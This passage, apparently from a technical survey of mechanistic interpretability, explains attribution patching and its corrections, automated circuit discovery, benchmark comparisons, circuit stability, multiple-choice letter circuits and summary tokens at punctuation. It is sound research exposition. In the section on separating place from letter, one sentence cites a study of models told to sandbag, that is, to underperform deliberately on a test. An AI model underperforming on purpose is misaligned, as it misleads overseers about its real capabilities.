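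Miller and colleagues note that finding circuits has historically required a large amount of researcher effort. Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours their work took, but they needed separate experiments to establish what each group of heads did. The result was a partial explanation of how a small model from 2019 handles one sentence pattern. It is unclear how much of this explanation carries over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the two names, so their behaviour may be more complicated.

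I would not expect that trade to look good for someone who only needs to know where a model holds a piece of information.

 

Nanda's reading list expresses a similar view of the field as a whole. Nanda learned a lot from replicating this circuit, but sees little value in more manual work like it on small models. Nanda is more hopeful about automating the search, including working out what each component does, and about using circuits to understand larger models on tasks that matter in practice.

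## Testing every component of a large model with gradients

Wang and colleagues could search GPT-2 small head by head because it has only 144 heads. Each exact patch needs its own run of the model (a forward pass), and larger models have far more places to patch. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads (48 layers of 25). Patching each head separately at every token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and patching each MLP neuron the same way takes about 31 million. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-token combinations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing them all for one pair of prompts would take about ten months at 100 forward passes a second.

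Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once.

### A linear estimate of every patch

The source run supplies the activation and the destination run receives it. In denoising, the source is the clean run and the destination is the corrupted one. Let f(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when the researcher sets one activation in the destination run to *a* and lets everything after it compute as usual. An exact patch measures

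f(a_source) − f(a_destination)

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line, and the gradient ∇f gives the slope of that line. The first-order approximation of the patch's effect is therefore

effect ≈ (a_source − a_destination) · ∇f(a_destination)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. If a patch would change an activation from (1, 2) to (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

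Every patch starts from the same unpatched destination run, so one backward pass supplies all the gradients. A backward pass, also used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, starts at the output and moves back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each activation would change the metric. The procedure takes one forward pass to save the source activations, another to save the destination activations, and one backward pass. After that, each component's score needs only a subtraction and a dot product.

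A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the method's two forward passes and one backward pass are equivalent to four forward passes. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, exact patching takes 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all tokens together, then patch individual tokens only for the heads that mattered.

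### When the softmax is saturated

The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. An attention head shows how. The head gives each earlier token a match score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens to choose from, "Mary" and "John", the weight on "Mary" is

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

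where *s* is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". In this invented example, the head adds 4*w* to the logit difference. In the destination run *s* is −8, and patching in the source run's query would raise it to 2.

| | s | Weight on "Mary" | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination run | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| After the patch | 2 | 0.881 | 3.52 |

The exact effect is 3.52. The slope at the starting point is 4w(1 − w), or about 0.0013, and *s* changes by 10, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.013. This estimate makes the head look irrelevant, although it decides the answer. The head's softmax is saturated, meaning the weight is so close to 0 that small changes in the score hardly affect it.

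Patching in the opposite direction gives a much better estimate. At *s* = 2 the slope is 0.42, so the estimated effect of changing *s* to −8 is −4.2, while the true effect is −3.52.

### Small and large activations

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for the outputs of most whole layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer works as an extension of the token vectors.

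A linear approximation works best for small changes. It is therefore better suited to patching a single head, which contributes only a small part of the residual stream, than to patching the whole stream at one token, which replaces everything the model has computed there.

The rescaling step before each part of a layer makes this worse, because it cancels any change in a vector's length and so makes the gradient zero along the vector's own direction. A head's output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream, so the estimate misses little. But when a patch replaces the whole stream, much of the change can lie along the old vector, and the estimate leaves that part out. Nanda expected estimates for the residual stream to be nearly perfect close to the output, where little computation remains, but found that rescaling ruined them there too.

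The residual stream has few places to patch, so researchers can often avoid this problem by using ordinary patching there instead of estimating the effects with gradients, as Rogers did. Kramár and colleagues also suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, and attribution patching for heads and neurons.

### Correcting the estimates

Researchers will catch a component that the sweep overrates when they patch it exactly, but they are unlikely to check one that it underrates. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for the causes of underrating, and their method, AtP\*, corrects for the two they found.

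The first cause is saturated attention. For queries and keys, AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the invented example, it would multiply the true change in weight, 0.880, by 4 and get the correct answer, 3.52. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the approximation overstates the reduction by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When it blocks the later layer, the direct effect of 5 remains, so the neuron's average is above zero.

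In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, such as patching components in groups. AtP\* found some important components that plain attribution patching had missed. The repeated backward passes helped mainly with single prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. For tests over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend adding only the attention correction for heads and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

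Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's outputs, can reduce the error more generally. It averages the slopes at several points between the destination and source values. With five evenly spaced points in the softmax example (−7, −5, −3, −1 and 1), the estimate is 3.57, close to the true value of 3.52. One version moves the model's input vectors gradually from one prompt to the other. With five steps, it takes roughly five times as much computation as plain attribution patching. Another version moves the activations one layer at a time, so the computation also grows with the number of layers.

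Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. They added the next term of the approximation:

effect ≈ δ · ∇f + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the source activation minus the destination activation, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how the slope changes with the activation. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%. They did not test the attention correction in AtP\*, and their result does not refute it, because a query or key feeds directly into a softmax.

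The method calculates the second term for the whole network. For large changes, it divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
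| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works very well on name sentences in two of these models but does little for factual recall. In the factual prompts, a random token replaced one word, which may disturb the model more than swapping one name for another. In Pythia-410M, the patches changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

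The five-step method is about as accurate as integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang describe integrated gradients as infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 days of GPU time per task, but they are describing their own version, which handles each head separately. The version that changes the input gradually takes much less compute, and other researchers have run it on the same Llama model.

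Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that were wrong by that much. By their count, correcting one head takes two backward passes per prompt. An exact patch of that head takes one forward pass and leaves no error, so it is the better choice when only a few heads have doubtful estimates.

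### Automated circuit discovery

A circuit consists of connections as well as components. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for both in an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with the full network and works back from the output. At each connection between two components, it replaces the signal with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the connection for good. The remaining connections form the circuit.

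ACDC needs at least one forward pass per connection, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections. It also can't test them all in parallel, because each test depends on which connections ACDC has already removed.

Syed and colleagues replaced these tests with attribution patching, in a method called edge attribution patching. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the gradient at that input can be used for every connection leading into it. A connection's score is the dot product of the gradient at the receiver's input and the change in the sender's output between the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass again score every connection, and the researcher keeps the connections with the largest scores. The main result of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* is that the method was better than automated circuit discovery at recovering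 circuits that people had found by hand.

### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

Agreement with a handmade circuit is a limited test, since the handmade circuit may be incomplete. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. It covers four tasks: the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

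Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking, starting with 0.1% of the network. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where *m* is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. The table shows this score for some of the methods.

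| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
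| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average. Selecting whole components did badly, partly because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

Exact patching did worse on Qwen than its approximation did. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain the result. Exact patching also measures connections one at a time, so it can miss how they act together. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the activation version of integrated gradients ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, while exact patching did so 28% of the time, which is worse than chance.

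*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later that year in which teams improved on some of these scores. One team averaged the rankings from several methods and lowered the score on Qwen's colour questions to 0.04. The gain was larger on the benchmark's other score, which keeps rising when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. The combined ranking scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs. But the team submitted results only for the two smallest models.

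The circuit with the better faithfulness score is not always the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by ACDC, edge attribution patching and two other methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. Some disagreement is expected, because the score compared probabilities and the test on new prompts mostly compared answers. The loss from choosing the circuit with the better score can also be small. When the researchers made small and large edits to published circuits and used the same kind of replacement activations throughout, the worse of two edited circuits had the better score in 4% to 8% of cases, with an average loss of 1 to 4 percentage points.

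### How much the circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit that one of these methods finds as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll, rather than a fixed fact about the model. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They also paraphrased the prompts, varied the corruption, and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median. The tasks were the John and Mary sentences, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

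To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, would score 60 / 140, or 0.43.

Nearly all of these variations changed the circuits substantially. Varying several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small produced many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

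The instability is present even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences and found that the effects varied greatly from sentence to sentence. Some of this variation reflects how the model works. Kramár and colleagues, for example, saw components that mattered only for one particular name. Gradient estimates add their own errors, and selecting connections by a cutoff magnifies both the variation and the errors, because two connections with nearly equal average scores can fall on opposite sides of it.

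Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. Resampling can also improve the search. One team in the 2025 competition discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples, and made two other changes to the selection step. Arad and colleagues report that the team's circuits matched or beat the earlier methods on the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small and Qwen. The team did worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over the inputs.

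### From a fast sweep to exact patches

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and later evidence supports that use. The researcher sorts the components by the size of their estimated effects, then measures their exact effects with activation patching, starting with the largest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this procedure on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. With about 256 exact patches per layer, the procedure found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

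Accurate values for all the neurons can take many more patches. To bring the total error in a layer down to 1% of the total effect, the researchers had to patch 32 neurons for matching verbs to subjects, 2,416 for the John and Mary sentences, and 5,664 for factual recall. They could reduce the error by using some of the patches on a representative sample of neurons and adding the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. For the same computing time, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%. It made little difference to finding the top ten, which the simpler procedure already did almost perfectly.

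A shortlist can still omit an important component. In GPT-2 small, one of the previous token heads in the circuit for the John and Mary sentences has the seventh-largest effect of any head. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

Kramár and colleagues estimate this risk without testing every component individually. They patch random groups of the components left off the shortlist and compare groups that contain a given component with groups that do not. With enough groups, they can put an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist has missed, at a chosen level of confidence. If the limit is too high, the researcher can extend the shortlist and patch more components exactly.

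## Multiple-choice questions: a circuit only partly understood

GPT-2 small can pick the right name in the John and Mary sentences, but answering a multiple-choice question with the letter of the right option takes a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this ability in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, to test whether methods that worked on small models would still work. They located the components that output the letter, but could only partly explain what those components represent.

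### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam questions. To answer one, a model has to work out which option is right and then output that option's letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% right when it had to name the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of each option instead. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% by letter and 65% by text. On a simpler test, which asked only which option matched a given word, the smaller versions answered with one of the four letters but did no better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues therefore treated naming the letter as a separate skill and did not study how the model knows the answer.

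Each prompt listed options (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter. The contrastive pairs were less closely matched than those in the experiments on names, since each consisted of two separately drawn questions with different correct letters. The researchers copied activations at the last token from one question to the other. The questions also differed in subject and wording, but they compared only the logits of the four letters, which removes most of the effect of those differences.

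### The components that output the letter

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Because the final vector is a sum, one run is enough to calculate what every head and MLP layer adds directly to each letter's logit. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter, not counting components that work against it. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six MMLU topics in the study.

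The heads fell into four rough groups according to where they attend from the last token.

| Group | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The letter of the right option |
| Single letter heads | One fixed letter, whichever option is right |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens, probably to strengthen a signal already there |

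Patching the 45 components one at a time produced effects that only loosely matched their direct contributions. On questions where B was the correct answer, almost every component had a negative effect, which the researchers could not explain. They suspect that backup heads distorted the measurements.

Head 18 in layer 24 had little direct effect on the answer letters, but patching it had a very large effect. The head attends to the end of the right option's text, and path patching showed that its large effect is indirect, because its output determines where the correct letter heads attend. The researchers call heads of this kind content gatherers.

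The layout of the prompt supports this account. Each letter comes before its option's text, and information in Chinchilla moves only forward, so the vector at "B" can't contain information about whether option B is right. The correct letter heads must mostly get the choice from somewhere else and attend to the letters only to find the matching one. But a letter's vector can contain information about whether an earlier option was right, and at least one head may use this.

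### Place in the list or letter of the alphabet

To learn what information the correct letter heads use, Lieberum and colleagues collected the heads' queries at the last token and their keys at the four letters on 1,024 prompts. After subtracting the averages, they found that three directions captured 65–80% of the variation. When patched in, attention calculated from these three directions alone had the same effect as attention calculated from the full vectors.

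In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the correct option's cluster, though less cleanly. Four evenly spaced points need exactly three dimensions, so on these questions the heads seem to use little information beyond each option's identity.

The researchers guessed that the clusters stand for an option's place in the list: first, second, third or fourth. But the second option in an ordinary test is always B, so the clusters could equally stand for the letters. The researchers changed the prompts to separate the two possibilities and repeated the patch.

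| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | The patch works about as well as before |
| No introductory sentence | The patch works about as well as before |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | The patch recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | The model does badly even without a patch, and these heads seem to contribute nothing |

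The heads seem to use a mixture of an answer's place in the list and its letter. Random letters made a difference, so the heads do not track place alone. The patch still partly worked, which suggests they do not track only the letters A to D either. With random letters, the keys and queries still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter along them, and with numbers they were shorter still. A head multiplies query by key, so halving the length of both cuts the match score to a quarter. The heads do not simply use the token's position in the prompt, because the patched questions differed in length.

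Lieberum and colleagues also described what the heads do as a short program that numbers the options, looks up the number of the correct one and copies that option's label. They warn that this is only a first approximation, and that the details it leaves out probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

The study located the last steps of the task, from the text of the right option to its letter. It did not explain how the model determines which option is right, how the content gatherers find that option, or how position and letter combine in the keys. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Nanda describes the result as "pretty messy" and the work as "a many month manual slog". In the comments, a member of the team points out that if the second option was always labelled B in training, nothing would have pushed the model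 to distinguish position from letter.

### Separating place from letter

Behavioural experiments have the same difficulty. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studied models told to underperform on a test. It could not determine whether the models favoured a position in the list or a letter, because each position always had the same letter in its prompts.

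Patching can show whether a vector carries the right option's place in the list or its letter, if the two prompts differ in both. Suppose the first option is right in a prompt with the labels A to D, and the researcher patches in a vector from a prompt with the labels Q, Z, R and X, where the third option is right. The model should answer "C", the third label in its own prompt, if the vector carries the place, and "R" if it carries the letter.

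Mueller and colleagues included tests of this kind in their benchmark. They trained a method to find the directions that represent an option's place, then patched only those directions. The questions were about colours, and the pairs changed the place, the letters or both. At the best layer, Gemma-2 2B gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, Llama-3.1 8B 91% and Qwen-2.5 0.5B 100%. These models represent an option's place in a form that researchers can separate from its letter, although the dataset had only about 100 examples.

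In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found signs that the model encodes the right option's position before its label. They patched the last token's vector in Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model. Layer 24 was decisive when the two prompts differed in the right option's position. When the position stayed the same and the labels changed from letters to numbers, the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

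The delay also appears with unusual labels. When the choices were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers assigned some probability to A, B, C and D, even though these were not in the prompt. The model then switched abruptly to the right label at layer 29. This did not happen with labels from 1 to 4. Wiegreffe and colleagues think the late correction could explain why some models struggle with unfamiliar labels.

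Place may also be an unreliable cue in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models that had to retrieve one item from a list of pairs, such as the person who loves pie. As the list grew, the signal for place became noisy in the middle, and the models also used other cues, including the word paired with the item. A mixture of cues in Chinchilla would therefore not be unusual, though the study did not test that model on four-option multiple-choice questions.

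### When the model chooses

Patching only the last token can miss a choice that the model made at an earlier token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such a choice in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on school science questions to identify which of the four options the model would pick. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", but only in late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

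To find out what information the probes were using, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, and did not retrain the probes. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but could no longer predict its letter. Near the answer, they could still predict the letter but no longer identified the position. The models appear to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later.

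To test whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues also patched the directions that the probes read. Patching at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the answer. When they patched at the final opening bracket, the recovery score rose sharply, sometimes above 1. The probes can read the choice at the line break, but the experiment does not show that the models use that copy to answer.

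Patching at the line break after each option gave better causal evidence. A single direction there indicates whether the option just read is right. The researchers used two types of corrupted prompt, one that swapped the letters and one that swapped the options' texts. They patched this direction between options with the same letter, which in effect marked a different option as right. The recovery scores were 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. When they matched options by text instead, the scores were at most 0.05.

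Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is coupled to the letter, but the difference has a simpler explanation. The same text is the correct answer in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one high score with another and should change nothing. If so, the experiment shows that the models use a score stored after each option, but not that the score is attached to the letter.

The separation matters for interpreting benchmark results. A model that answers "C" when B is right may have chosen the wrong option, or chosen the right one and given it the wrong letter. Both errors produce the same answer, but the model's activations at the line breaks should differ. Wong and colleagues did not test this on the models' mistakes, and they used one prompt format and two fairly small models.

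### Testing a condition and choosing the word

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, applied a similar separation to rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". A model has to test the condition and then output the word assigned to the result. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, using prompts that gave the rule, eight examples and a new number.

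Suppose the number is 7, so the answer is "dog". The researchers patched in the last token's residual stream from three other prompts, one layer at a time. Under a swapped rule, the answer is "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" otherwise.

| Source of the patch | Condition | Source's answer | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
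| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

The first patch changes the answer at either stage, so only the two patches with swapped rules can be used to distinguish the stages. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the effect of patches at layers 20 to 22 depended on the condition. The swapped rule with the same number never changed the answer, while the swapped rule with the other number changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23, the swapped rule changed the answer 99% of the time with the same number and 0% of the time with the other number.

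A change of answer here means that "cat" became more probable than "dog". A patch that disrupted the model could cause this by accident while leaving both words with negligible probability, so the researchers counted a change only if the two words together kept at least 30% of the probability. This threshold is lenient, since other words can still take up to 70%. Random vectors of the same length as the real ones changed the answer about 2% of the time, and vectors from unrelated prompts with the same condition and answer did so about 4% of the time.

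Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in six languages, translating everything except the numbers and the answer words. The condition was clearly detectable in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed the threshold at the layer chosen by the study's rule but passed at another. The gap between the stages varied. In Qwen, the condition was most detectable at layer 23, but the word was not detectable until layer 30.

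The middle layers might hold the number itself instead of the result of the test, since copying a 3 or 7 would give the same pattern. A patch between rules with different thresholds could distinguish the two. For example, one could take the layer's activation from a prompt with the number 6 and the rule "greater than 7", where the condition is false, and patch it into the prompt above. The answer should change to "cat" if the layer holds the result, but stay "dog" if it holds the number, because 6 is greater than 5. The researchers did not run this experiment. Their best evidence that the layer holds the result is that patching one learned direction for true and false recovered 0.67 of the effect in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.03 for a random direction.

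They found no comparable general mechanism for choosing the word. At the later layers, they trained a patch of one to eight directions that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly on new prompts in all three models. The same patch switched "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the patch also worked for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese, so in that model it depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule.

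From this they predict that a change of wording will disrupt interventions on the condition less than interventions on the answer. If a system's instructions say to refuse medical questions and answer all others, an intervention on the condition should still work when "refuse" is changed to "decline", but an intervention on the answer word probably would not. They have not tested this on such instructions, but the condition appeared at nearly the same layers in Gemma-3-4B when the answers were "block" and "allow".

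## Sentiment, truth and confidence stored at punctuation and line breaks

In the multiple-choice experiments by Wong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B stored a score for each option at the line break after it. Other researchers have found information about sentiment, truth and confidence at the comma, full stop or line break after a phrase, as well as at the words that convey the meaning.

Models may store information at punctuation because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "John hates parties," the vector at "hates" can't contain anything about parties. The vector at "parties" can cover the whole clause, but the clause might still continue ("parties that start late") until the comma shows that it has ended. Attention heads can therefore gather information about the finished clause at the comma, which has little meaning of its own to store. Later tokens can then attend to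 the comma instead of to each word. A token used this way is called a summary token.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) measured how much of the preceding text each token's vectors contain by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from that token's vectors alone. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best at punctuation marks and words such as "the", and worst at nouns. Deleting all punctuation also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a test of long documents from 38.8% to 35.9%. But the deletion also makes the text harder to parse, so the drop is weak evidence that the model stores summaries at punctuation.

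### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early causal evidence in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends "John feels very", and they measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Some of the attention heads involved attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words in that phrase.

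To measure what the commas contributed, the researchers patched in values (the vectors that attention heads copy) from a story with the opposite feelings. Changing the words normally changes the commas' vectors too, because the commas attend to the words. They therefore kept the commas' original values while patching the words, and patched only the commas in a separate run. They also fixed the attention weights so that the model couldn't stop attending to the commas.

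| Patched values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Words and commas | −75% |
| Words only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas contributed about as much as all the words before them. In a version with full stops, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase.

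The same team had found a direction in Pythia's activations that separates positive from negative text. They tested it on real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, so the commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy. They account for only about a quarter of the effect on logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed at every token and by 18% when it was removed only at the commas.

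Summary tokens need not be punctuation marks. In reviews ending "Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small gathered the sentiment at the last "movie".

Models also differ in how much they depend on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, compared with one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in a Gemma model. The GPT-2 result may overstate how much the model uses punctuation to store summaries, because the prompt in the study's example ends with the question mark, and the answer has to be available at the end of the prompt in the late layers whatever token is there.

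Their patching experiment avoids this problem. They overwrote the vector at the full stop after one fact with the vector from the full stop after another, then asked about the new fact. At layer 4, the DeepSeek model gave the answer that matched the new fact about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, the patch had almost no effect at any layer.

### Choosing where to study truth

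In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide which activations to study. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then patched in activations from the same prompt with "Chicago" replaced by "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They measured how much this shifted the model's output between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

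The patches had large effects at three places: the city's name, the end of the prompt, and the end of the statement, meaning its last word and full stop. The vectors at the name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. At the end of the statement, the model has processed the whole claim but not yet produced an answer, so Marks and Tegmark guessed that the vectors there store whether the claim is true.

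They studied the full stop at layer 15 more closely because the vectors for true and false statements separated clearly there. The last word was less suitable because its vectors sometimes grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

The Toronto patch alone could not confirm the guess, because the two prompts differ in the city as well as in truth. As a further test, Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, and added it to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. This scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one. Subtracting the same difference from true statements scored 0.97 on the equivalent scale.

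Some of this effect may come from plausibility. A direction based on likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test, and true statements about vocabulary are usually also likely. The location also varies by topic, as LLaMA-2-70B stored the relevant information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

A model might store whether a statement is true before anyone asks because this helps it predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions. This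 shows one way such a direction can arise, though in a model far simpler than LLaMA.

### Is confidence stored or computed on request?

When someone asks a model how confident it is in an answer, the model might evaluate the answer at that point, or it might retrieve an evaluation it made while producing the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these two accounts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers.

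Each prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to rate the answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence:". Gemma's activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions, which come later. If the line break holds a confidence signal that affects the rating, Gemma must have computed that signal before the request.

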